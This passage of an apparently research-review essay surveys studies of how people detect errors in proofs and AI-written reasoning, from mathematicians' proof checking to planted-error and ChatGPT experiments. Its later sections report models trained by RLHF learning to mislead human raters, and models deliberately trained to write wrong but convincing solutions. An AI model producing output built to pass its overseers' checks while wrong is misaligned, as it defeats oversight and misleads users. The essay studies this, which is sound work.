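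The mathematicians met 225 statements that they could reasonably have judged. They accepted 122 immediately without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on 6. In the other 77 cases they explained why they accepted the statement:

- 15 times they constructed a short proof of it.
- 33 times they gave an informal argument from the properties of the objects involved.
- 19 times they relied on examples.
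- 10 explanations fitted none of these groups.

Even experts verify few steps formally. They may have silently checked some of the steps they accepted immediately, since thinking aloud captures only what people put into words. But some of the checks they described were brief. One mathematician read that 3ᵏ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 whenever k is even, tried k = 2, got 10, and moved on. To check that every positive integer is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2, the same person tried a few numbers up to 6 and decided that the claim sounded reasonable.

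Both claims are true, and checking small cases is often sensible. It would expose the false step in the primes argument, where 5 passes and 9 fails. It works less well for claims that first fail on a larger number. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39 but not for 40. Weber suggests that his participants may have seen how to turn their examples into a proof, or may have been satisfied that the step was very probably right, but he did not ask them which. If they were satisfied with a high probability, the small risks could add up over a long derivation, as in the simple model of missed errors.

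People's accounts of how they check proofs are unreliable. Several of Weber's mathematicians said they read through a proof quickly to get an overview before examining the details. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, mathematicians were, on average, halfway through their reading time when they first looked at the last line. One participant said she usually scanned a proof first, but her eye movements showed otherwise. These proofs may have been too short to need an overview. However, Selden and Selden's students also gave competent-sounding accounts of checking step by step, even though their first verdicts were poor.

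Inglis and Alcock think that training might improve students' checking. They cite an experiment in which a short lesson on explaining a text to oneself raised scores on a later comprehension test by 30%. The test measured how well readers understood a text they could assume was correct, so it doesn't show whether the lesson would also help them find errors.

### When experts disagree

The argument with a gap divided mathematicians in both studies. In Weber's interviews, all eight noticed that the step from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" lacked a reason, and all could supply the missing theorem. Five called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one said its validity depended on what the student's class had already proved. Because all eight had found the gap, a hit rate based on their verdicts would measure differences in standards rather than skill.

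Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*). The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

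Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. If the mathematicians had simply overlooked a flaw, many would probably have changed their verdict once someone pointed it out. They could also have been reluctant to abandon a verdict they had already given, which might explain part of the result.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement when they asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one, but agreement on the other three was above 98%. The mathematicians accepted two standard textbook proofs and all rejected an argument that relied only on empirical evidence. None of these three was an ordinary-looking proof with a hidden error, so we can learn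 little from them about how well mathematicians find such errors. The results do suggest that mathematicians mostly agree on what a normal proof looks like, and disagree over unusual methods or how much an author may leave unsaid.

### Papers, spreadsheets and a reviewed benchmark

We can learn little from short proofs about how many errors survive in longer work that experts have already checked. In *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes that there is little evidence beyond anecdote about how often published proofs are wrong or what reduces their errors.

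Medical journals have tested their reviewers more directly, by sending them manuscripts with planted errors. In experiments by Baxt and colleagues (1998), Godlee and colleagues (1998) and Schroter and colleagues (2008), the average reviewer reported only a minority of the planted errors. Most reviewers in the Baxt experiment did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Schroter and colleagues trained some of their reviewers, but the training made only a small difference to the number of errors they found.

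These results look much worse than the mathematicians' perfect score, but the tasks differ. A research paper has many more places to look for errors, and many of its faults concern study design, which calls for judgment more than deduction. The researchers also counted only the errors that reviewers wrote in their reports. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest, so some apparent misses may be errors that reviewers noticed but didn't report.

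Spreadsheets are closer to AI calculations because each cell can depend on earlier ones and a wrong formula can still produce a plausible number. Raymond Panko, who has reviewed experiments on spreadsheet inspection, reports that people working alone miss a substantial share of errors. Teams find more, but not all. If two inspectors each caught 60% of errors independently, they would catch 84% between them. The gain is smaller when both tend to miss the same errors, as they may if both recalculate the numbers and neither checks whether the formula is the right one.

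Expert review also left many errors in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Experts had written and reviewed the problems, yet Epoch AI's audit in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, including some in the answers that researchers use to score AI systems. This figure is not the reviewers' miss rate, which also depends on how many errors they removed before the problems entered the collection.

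### What readers infer from the author

Someone who checks a person's work usually knows something about the author. The author may have a reputation, may hedge at a difficult point, or may belong to a group with familiar weaknesses, such as students who confuse a theorem with its converse. Selden and Selden argue that mathematicians try to set this knowledge aside. They say a mathematician may believe a theorem because a well-known author announced it and still read the proof as if the theorem were in doubt.

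Six of the eight mathematicians Weber interviewed said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they were more likely to assume a dubious statement was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that with a colleague's proof he would assume the steps were probably correct and work hard to justify them. Another said he usually dismissed strange steps in student work as nonsense, partly because he would otherwise never finish his grading. Publication can also make readers more trusting. One mathematician said that if he didn't understand a step in a published proof from an unfamiliar field, he would probably just believe it.

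Reputation also affects whether anyone attempts a difficult check. Shinichi Mochizuki claimed a proof of the abc conjecture, a major problem in number theory, and Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that mathematicians took it seriously because of his reputation. When Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix objected to the proof, their reputations ensured that people listened. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his work, and reputation did not settle which side was right.

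There is less evidence that knowing the author changes how many errors a reader finds. The interviews are self-reports, and the eye-tracking results give some reason to doubt them. Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' names from some of their reviewers and found no clear difference in the number of planted weaknesses reviewers reported. That experiment did not compare famous authors with obscure ones, so it does not rule out an effect of reputation. None of these experiments varied how hesitant an author sounded or told readers where the author tended to go wrong, so whether readers use those cues well remains untested.

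Authorship clearly influenced how much justification mathematicians demanded. One of Weber's participants rejected the argument about multiples of 3 because he reasoned that a class asked to prove that theorem could not yet have learned the fact that fills the gap. Otherwise, the exercise would be pointless. Another said that the same argument would be fine from Weber but perhaps not from a student. An AI system can write like a colleague but make a mistake that a first-year student might make, so neither the standard for colleagues nor the one for students is easy to apply to its work. A reader who gives it the benefit of the doubt, as they would a colleague, may supply reasons for a false step.

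## Experiments in which people look for planted errors

Researchers who plant an error in a derivation know where it is, so they can measure how often readers find it. Few have done this with AI-written solutions. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment, in which American undergraduates checked short solutions to grade-school word problems. The experiment compared four ways of displaying the steps.

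### One wrong step in a short calculation

One problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that measures 10 six-inch tiles by 20 six-inch tiles. A correct solution finds that the room is 60 inches by 120 inches, converts this to 5 feet by 10 feet, and multiplies to get 50 square feet. A solution with a planted unit error might divide the 60 inches by 10 instead of 12.

The wrong solutions came from an existing dataset that sorts errors into nine kinds, including miscalculations, wrong units, missing steps, invented information and numbers that don't match the problem. Every solution had four to seven steps. Each student checked ten solutions, one with no error and nine that each contained one error of a different kind. The students marked each solution correct or incorrect and had to name the faulty step in any they marked incorrect. They had no time limit, unlike the judges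 in some experiments with models trained to convince.

Each student saw only one of the four formats:

- Plain text showed the problem, the steps as a series of paragraphs, and the final answer.
- Interactive text showed the steps one at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back.
- Pseudo-code turned each step into a line that defined or updated a variable. Readers could run through the lines in order, as a programmer does when looking for a bug.
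- The graph showed quantities as boxes and the operations on them as connecting lines. For the bathroom problem, boxes for 10 tiles and 6 inches would lead to a box for 60 inches. Readers clicked through it from left to right.

The interactive text, the pseudo-code and the graph all kept the problem in view beside the solution. They also listed its key numbers in a short summary and gave each variable its own colour.

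Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 students and excluded four who had worked unusually fast or slowly. The table gives the results for the other 125.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step correctly named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
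| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants gave significantly more accurate verdicts and correctly named the faulty step significantly more often with all three interactive formats than with plain text. Verdict accuracy did not differ significantly among the interactive formats, and the time participants took did not differ significantly between any two formats.

### How much of the improvement is real

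The verdict scores are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked everything incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but say that a balanced set covering all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 solutions and might have tired the students. However, they could have used a balanced set of ten by giving each student only some of the nine kinds.

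The verdict scores still give a range for the share of wrong solutions each group rejected. For the plain-text group, it runs from about 71%, if every student judged the one correct solution correctly, to about 82%, if they all misjudged it. For the graph group, it runs from 84% to 95%. The graph group therefore rejected more of the wrong solutions however its students judged the correct one, but they may have been more inclined to reject any solution, right or wrong.

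Naming the faulty step is a better test, because a student who rejected every solution and guessed the step would name the right one only about one time in five. A greater willingness to reject solutions therefore can't explain most of the 19-point difference between plain text and the graph. The layout may explain some of it, since a step in its own box might be easier to name than one in a series of paragraphs.

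It isn't clear whether the 66.1% for plain text is a share of all wrong solutions or only of those that students rejected. If it covers only the rejected ones, plain-text readers found the error in only about half of all wrong solutions (47% to 54%), and graph readers found it in 72% to 81%.

The paper's statistics also contain apparent mistakes. Zhou and colleagues compared the four groups using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants together and compares the groups' ranks. They report the same result, H = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, naming the step and time. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce the same value, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors. The result for time is especially doubtful because the groups' average times differ by at most seven seconds, while the standard deviations are about 40 seconds. They also report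 a U statistic of 300.8 for one follow-up comparison, but U can only be a whole number or end in .5.

The graph's advantage over plain text is probably large enough to survive a correction. Interactive text's smaller advantage is less secure, since its printed p-value for verdicts was already 0.047.

The experiment can't show which feature helped. A student who sees a summary of the key numbers can check each step against it, which should expose an invented number in any format. Giving plain-text readers the same summary would have shown how much of the improvement came from the graph. Zhou and colleagues also compared the formats for each kind of error and found no significant differences. They conclude that the benefit is general, but each student saw only one example of each kind, so these comparisons use about 31 readings per format. Every group saw the steps, so the experiment also can't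 show whether seeing them is better than seeing only the answer.

### Why students missed easy errors

Even on the more favourable interpretation, plain-text readers failed to name the faulty step in a third of the wrong solutions. They were undergraduates who had all completed a mathematics course beyond high school, and the problems were written for children, so they probably knew enough to find nearly all the errors. They more likely missed errors because they didn't check every step. They spent about a minute on each solution, or roughly 9 to 16 seconds per step, including the time to read the problem. They were also anonymous volunteers and may have had little reason to be thorough.

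Almost every solution contained an error, which should have helped the students. They would probably have found a smaller share of the errors if only one solution in ten had contained one, because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

Because each wrong solution contained one planted error, the share of faulty steps that students identified is a rough estimate of the hit rate per step in the earlier model. Suppose a derivation has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error. If readers caught 66.1% of the errors, as students did with plain text, about 29% of the derivations they accepted would be flawed, compared with about 14% if they caught 85.2%, as students did with the graph.

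Both figures are probably too optimistic for real long derivations. A seven-step solution makes little demand on memory, and the students understood all the mathematics. A graph of 100 steps might also be harder to read than the text it replaces. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how length affects people's ability to find errors, or about readers who only partly understand the subject.

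### Missing reasons and invented details

A larger experiment compared kinds of error more thoroughly, but it used moral judgments instead of mathematics. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 paid online workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and one AI explanation that went through both step by step and ended with a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

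The researchers began with explanations that two people had checked for errors. They left some unaltered and changed the others in one of three ways:

- Omission: they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- Contradiction: they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest of the reasoning.
- Invented detail: they added something plausible that neither the picture nor the description supported.

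Half the explanations reached the verdict that the source dataset labels correct, and half reached the opposite verdict. The table shows how many participants reported an error.

| Explanation | All participants | Verdict agreed with the dataset | Verdict disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

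Counting reports about unaltered explanations as false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.7 for omissions, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. Participants were therefore much worse at distinguishing sound explanations from those with omissions, which, unlike contradictions and invented details, leave no text for a reader to point to.

Park and colleagues point out that some participants may have thought the missing premise too obvious to need stating. The mathematicians who disagreed about the argument with a gap had all noticed the gap, so people can notice a gap without objecting to it. The wording of the question may also have mattered, because some people wouldn't call a missing reason an error. An AI model detected 31% of omissions when Park and colleagues asked it the same general question. It detected 79% when they defined the three kinds of error for it, and its false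 alarms did not increase. They did not test whether these definitions would also help people.

### When readers agree with the conclusion

Participants reported more errors of every kind when the verdict disagreed with the dataset, even for unaltered explanations, where the share rose from 4% to 27%. Park and colleagues suggest that some people took disagreement with the verdict as evidence of a fault in the reasoning.

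In mathematics this would be a good inference, because a wrong answer means that at least one step is wrong or unjustified. It is also reasonable here, because a participant who thought the verdict was wrong could fairly suspect the reasoning behind it. So not all of the 27% are plain mistakes.

When the verdict agreed with the dataset, participants reported only about half of the contradictions and invented details, which is more worrying for people who check AI derivations. They were still at least as good at telling altered explanations from unaltered ones as when the verdict disagreed. For omissions, d′ was about 1.3 with agreement and 0.6 without it, though the 1.3 figure is rough because only a handful of people raised the false alarms behind the 4% rate. Agreement seems to have made participants less willing to report problems without making them worse at seeing them. Someone reading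 an AI's proof of a theorem they already believe may behave the same way.

Participants who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as those who saw an unaltered explanation, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who reported an error averaged 1.99. People who already trusted the system may have read less critically, so missing the error may not have caused the higher trust.

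Park and colleagues also report the share of people who missed an error and then gave a high rating for agreement or trust. They put it at 27.5% for omissions, about twice as high as for other kinds of error. However, their appendix gives 42% for omissions when the verdict agreed with the dataset and 35% when it didn't. Both are above 27.5%, so they can't average to it, and the true share is uncertain.

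### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how certain each explanation sounded. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "obvious". The share of participants who reported an error was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Average trust barely changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively.

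Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny, but some of the fall may reflect fewer false alarms. The percentages seem to include the unaltered explanations, because they average about 46%, which is close to the 48% average for all four kinds of explanation and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording could make people less willing to object to anything, whether or not it makes errors harder to notice. The fall was largest for omissions, however, which suggests that people did miss more real flaws.

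Omissions are probably hard to find in mathematics too, since studies of proof reading found something similar. But the detection rates probably don't carry over to mathematics. Participants could find an invented detail just by looking at the picture, and a contradiction by comparing two sentences, whereas a reader has to know or test an identity for cosine to see that it is false.

The effect of tone on mathematical readers is more speculative. Mathematicians often write "clearly" or "it is easy to see" just where they leave out a reason. The experiment didn't test these phrases, but they could be a problem in AI derivations if confident wording makes readers especially likely to overlook omissions.

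### Physics students and ChatGPT's own errors

Students who use a chatbot to learn are in a harder position than participants in these experiments, because nobody has told them to look for errors and they may not know the subject well enough to recognise one. Two early studies of physics students used ChatGPT's own mistakes instead of planted ones.

Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, gave 27 students with a background in physics half an hour to solve four problems with ChatGPT's help. The problems came from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for high school students. The researchers chose ones that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, could not solve directly. Students could rate each reply as good, neutral or bad, and two physicists later judged which replies were correct.

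The physicists judged only about 22% of the replies correct. The students rated 91% of the correct replies as good, but also 57% of the wrong ones. The students' percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings. If they covered every rating, students would have rated about 65% of replies as good. They actually rated 47% of all replies as good, or 66% with neutral ratings excluded. If students were equally likely to rate right and wrong replies as neutral, they rated about 40% of all wrong replies as good.

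The students had some ability to tell right replies from wrong ones. Excluding neutral ratings, they rated 43% of wrong replies and 9% of correct ones as bad, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. They also leaned strongly towards accepting replies, with a c of about 0.76. One student said in an interview that the detail in the replies could dazzle a reader. Another noticed that ChatGPT had contradicted itself but could still see the idea behind its answer.

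The students took their final answer from ChatGPT for 62% of the problems. They scored an average of 1.04 points out of 12, compared with 1.83 for 12 other students who used a search engine. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers recruited the two groups differently. All the ChatGPT users took part in person, while nine of the 12 search-engine users took part online. Krupp and colleagues also suspect their problems were too difficult for a realistic test. They didn't test the students again afterwards, so the scores don't measure how much the students learned.

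### What prior knowledge changes

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, looked more closely at the role of knowledge. They asked about 100 students at the University of Göttingen to rate four answers to each of three physics questions. For each question, ChatGPT had written three flawed answers and the researchers had written a correct sample solution. The students believed that ChatGPT had written all four.

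The easiest question was whether a solid or a hollow cylinder would roll down a slope faster. The solid one rolls faster because it has a smaller moment of inertia, meaning it takes less effort to set spinning. One of ChatGPT's answers correctly chose the solid cylinder but made a process error by saying it had the larger moment of inertia. People who tested the survey beforehand rated this answer the best of ChatGPT's five attempts.

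Most of the students had seen this question and its solution a few weeks earlier, and they could tell the answers apart. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the sample solution 4.03 for scientific accuracy and ChatGPT's three answers about 2.1 on average. They rated the language of ChatGPT's answers about 3.6 on average, so good writing didn't prevent them from rejecting physics they knew to be wrong.

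The hardest question was why scraps of paper in a glass of water gather in the middle of the bottom after someone stirs it. Friction slows the rotating water near the bottom, which sets up a flow towards the centre that carries the paper. One of ChatGPT's answers was that the current lifted the scraps, which then sank and came to rest in the middle because the currents balanced naturally. It didn't explain why the currents balanced there.

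Students rated this answer nearly as highly as the sample solution. According to the paper's abstract, they rated the two equally, but in the detailed results the sample solution scored slightly higher for accuracy, a statistically significant difference. Dahlkemper and colleagues think the answer did well because it contained no wrong statements and seemed to answer the question. If so, the students missed the same kind of fault as most participants in the moral-judgment experiment, who overlooked missing reasons.

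Students also estimated how well they would have done on each question in an exam. On the two easier questions, students with higher estimates rated the sample solution and ChatGPT's answers further apart in accuracy. On the hardest question, their estimates made no difference to this gap. Few students knew that topic, and a student's estimate is only a rough guide to knowledge, so the result doesn't show that expertise stops helping on hard questions. Physics staff, who rated the same answers before the main study, rated them further apart than students did, although only three staff members rated all the answers to the hardest question.

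Students who rated an answer's language highly also tended to rate its accuracy highly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. Dahlkemper and colleagues think this is a sign that good language influences judgments of accuracy. The influence could also run the other way, because an explanation that makes sense is easier to follow. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the language while keeping the physics the same, much as Park and colleagues varied tone.

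### Effects on learning

Li and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology studied how a chatbot's errors affect learning. According to Stevens News, they built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics, programmed it to make some mistakes, and placed it in an environment like an online course. Most learners struggled to notice the errors, even though they could consult reading materials and the internet. The errors they missed harmed their learning and their confidence in their own ability. The researchers did not fully randomise the experiment, so other differences between learners may have contributed to these effects.

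Learners may find it especially hard to notice an error that agrees with their own. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics teaching, cites earlier research in which students had more trouble detecting feedback that wrongly accepted their answer. Such feedback gives students no obvious reason to look again, while feedback that wrongly rejects a correct answer gives them a disagreement to investigate.

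Researchers at Stevens have also tested whether changing the chatbot's style would help. Learners noticed more of its logical errors when it wrote less. When it expressed uncertainty in every answer, they adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Because every answer carried a warning, the warnings couldn't help learners decide which answers to check.

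## Experiments with models trained to convince, to be checkable or to criticise

How easily readers can find a model's errors depends partly on what its developers rewarded during training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Scoring only whether the final answer is right does not favour steps that a person can follow. If the score depends on a person's approval, a wrong output scores as well as a correct one when the person can't tell them apart. Either kind of training could reduce the share of errors that readers find, even if the model made no more errors than before.

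### When only the answer counts

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although they still reached the right answer.

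The researchers then showed contractors solutions from before this training, from after 3,000 training steps and from after 7,000. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They could reliably tell right from wrong among the solutions from before the training, but they were noticeably slower and less accurate on the later ones. Accuracy dropped most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where readers most need to check its work.

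In one task, contractors had 45 seconds to judge a solution for the total weight of a container that holds five coloured animals, given how their weights compare. The solution works out each weight correctly, then adds them in one long line that repeats the whole sum after each addition. It also includes the statement that the pink frog "is a green toad". The final answer, 260 pounds, is correct. The instructions were to overlook odd language, judge the whole solution and use no scratch paper or calculator. They also included a warning that there might not be time to read everything.

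Seventy-five contractors took part, and the researchers excluded four who did no better than chance. The data contain 15,983 judgments, or more than 200 per person. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model. The contractors received no feedback on whether their verdicts were right.

Some of the fall in accuracy may be due to length. The students who had no time limit took about a minute to check each short solution to similar problems, so 45 seconds was already tight, and the trained model's solutions were longer. The experiment doesn't show whether a reader with more time would still have found the errors. The choice of problems may also have mattered. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems on which all the sampled solutions were right or all were wrong. If they applied this rule separately to each version of the model, the problems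 kept for the better versions would have been harder, and their solutions harder to check.

The scoring is also less detailed than the task, because the paper counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one. Contractors were instructed to reject solutions with process errors, but one who did so when the final answer was right would apparently have lost a point.

### What makes a solution checkable

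Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. They make this more precise with two conditions from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted solver. The conditions concern a model that writes a solution to each problem and a checker that accepts or rejects it.

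- Completeness: for every problem, the model's solution is correct and the checker accepts it.
- Soundness: for every problem, the checker rejects every incorrect solution that any model of the same class could write.

Soundness means that the checker catches every wrong solution (a hit rate of 100%), even those written to get past it. Completeness requires that the model always be right and that the checker never raise a false alarm about its solutions. The first of these requirements has little to do with how easy the model's work is to check. No real model or person meets either condition, so researchers ask how close a model and its checker come.

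Readability alone doesn't meet the soundness condition. A fluent style makes right solutions easy to accept, but it doesn't help readers reject wrong solutions written in the same style. The wrong cosine solution, which gave 28 instead of 152, was also easy to read.

### Writing for a smaller model

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a model to write checkable solutions. They trained a much smaller model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the smaller one accepted. They also trained the smaller model on wrong solutions designed to fool it, so that the larger model could not succeed through superficial features that right and wrong solutions share. They repeated this process over several rounds.

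Over the rounds, the contractors became more accurate and reached correct verdicts faster. By the end, the solutions were as legible as those from before training, and the model solved many more problems. It had been trained to write solutions that a small model would accept, without using the contractors' verdicts, so what it learned carried over to people. Kirchner and colleagues found this surprising. It may be partly because small models and hurried people both do worse on long, convoluted text, though the experiment did not test this.

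The result held when the checking model used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced repetitive filler. When the checking model was as large as the solver, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the solver could too easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. They also say that better settings might have fixed both problems.

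The model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies in the original study as about 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other.

Whether checkable solutions are worth the loss in accuracy depends on how well the reader finds errors. Suppose a user accepts every answer from the more accurate model because its solutions are unreadable. At 80% accuracy, false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) is 20%. Suppose another user checks solutions from the 60% model and wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones. This user must catch about 66% of the wrong solutions to bring false trust down to 20%, and would then accept only 54 right answers per hundred problems,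 compared with 80 from the unreadable model. A better reader could get false trust well below 20%, which is impossible when the solutions can't be checked.

### Wrong solutions written to pass

During the same training, Kirchner and colleagues collected wrong solutions written to convince the checking model. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were more often correct except in one place. When the researchers had GPT-4 rate short portions of each solution, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating stayed low.

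In one solution from late in training, the model calculates what two flatmates must each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint costs 50 dollars and covers 400 square feet. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concludes that the flatmates need four gallons instead of three and owe 100 dollars each instead of 75. The remaining arithmetic is right. A reader might catch the error by noticing that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, but someone who only checks that each line follows from the previous one has to redo an awkward division. Some errors from the same stage were less subtle, such as a statement in another solution that November has 11 days.

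Contractors still caught a comparatively high share of these wrong solutions, but the share fell over the rounds. This evidence is weak because it comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, and they had one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so as the errors became subtler, the contractors also became more experienced and possibly more tired. Practice could have made the measured fall smaller than the true one, and boredom could have caused some or all of it.

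### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The legibility tax may arise because a model uses the same text to solve a problem and to explain the solution. Solving the problem may require false starts and shorthand that would confuse a reader. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn its working into a clear justification, which they expected to reduce or remove the tax.

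Kim and Lee first trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a second model, the translator, to keep the solver's answer but rewrite its work in a form that a smaller checking model could verify. They also removed correctness from the definition of completeness, which now requires only that the checker accept the solution whenever it is right. A model that sometimes gets problems wrong can therefore still count as checkable.

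The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. In Kim and Lee's own version of the original method, one model did both jobs and answered only 22.3% of the problems correctly.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit. The model in the original method could not work out the problem before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, which used different models, training one model to do both jobs reduced accuracy far less.

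Kim and Lee tested no human readers. They say that the rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but their own example shows that such solutions aren't necessarily easier to check. The problem asks how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. The solver computes 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and gets 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's version states that 42 books were borrowed on the first day, computes 126 for the second, and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

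A translator that Kim and Lee trained to mislead wrote almost the same text, with the same two steps, but gave the answer as 126. A reader can tell the two texts apart only by remembering what the question asked and supplying the missing step. This is easy in the problem about library books, but in a long derivation, a translator that drops steps would leave the kind of gap that readers in earlier experiments were worst at noticing.

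Kim and Lee count a rewrite as faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's work, even if its reasoning is different. The rewrite is therefore a post-hoc explanation, and its errors need not match those in the original working. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, so a faithful translator must write up a wrong answer for each of those. Their training gives highly convincing write-ups of wrong answers a lower score, but without a human test we can't know whether readers would find those answers easier to reject.

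### When approval counts

Many developers also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch, using reading comprehension and programming tasks, not mathematics.

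In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story or article and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelance workers, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but its roughly 5,000 tokens were far too many to read in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups had passed a trial round and earned more for correct verdicts.

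For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two kinds of feedback, one specific to this kind of question and one from general comparisons of chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they used an automatic substitute for human checks. It agreed with human raters nearly as closely as the raters agreed with one another.

The table shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs, and how often their verdicts were wrong overall. The acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two stages are compared on the same questions.

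| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After | All verdicts that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific feedback | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general feedback | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. After training with task-specific feedback, the raters' verdicts were less reliable than a coin toss.

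The figures suggest that raters became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, rather than simply more lenient. In programming, the share of all outputs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, and their error rate rose by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the additional errors were wrong programs that raters now accepted. Leniency would have led them to accept more of the correct programs too, and they did not. In reading with task-specific feedback, approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6, so raters must also have rejected more right answers than before. The results show a sign of greater leniency only with general feedback, and it is small.

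The raters put no less effort into judging the trained model's work. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. On programming questions, they spent slightly longer on its work after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which raters noticed. Afterwards it argued consistently for its choice, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programmers often looked first for code that would fail on unusual inputs, and the trained coding model made fewer obvious errors of that kind. Its wrong programs were also more tangled, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which these programs could pass. One wrong program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

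Something similar could happen with derivations. If training removes the slips readers look for first, such as arithmetic errors and contradictions between lines, readers who check quickly will find nothing wrong, and the remaining errors will be harder to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct, and these models misled raters much less often. This seems to conflict with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correctness made solutions harder to judge, but the results may be compatible. In the reading task, this training taught the model to choose better answers but not to explain them, so raters often said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not accepting the answer, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had to decide either way. An unconvincing explanation can keep a reader from trusting a wrong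 answer without helping them find the error.

### A dispute about the cause

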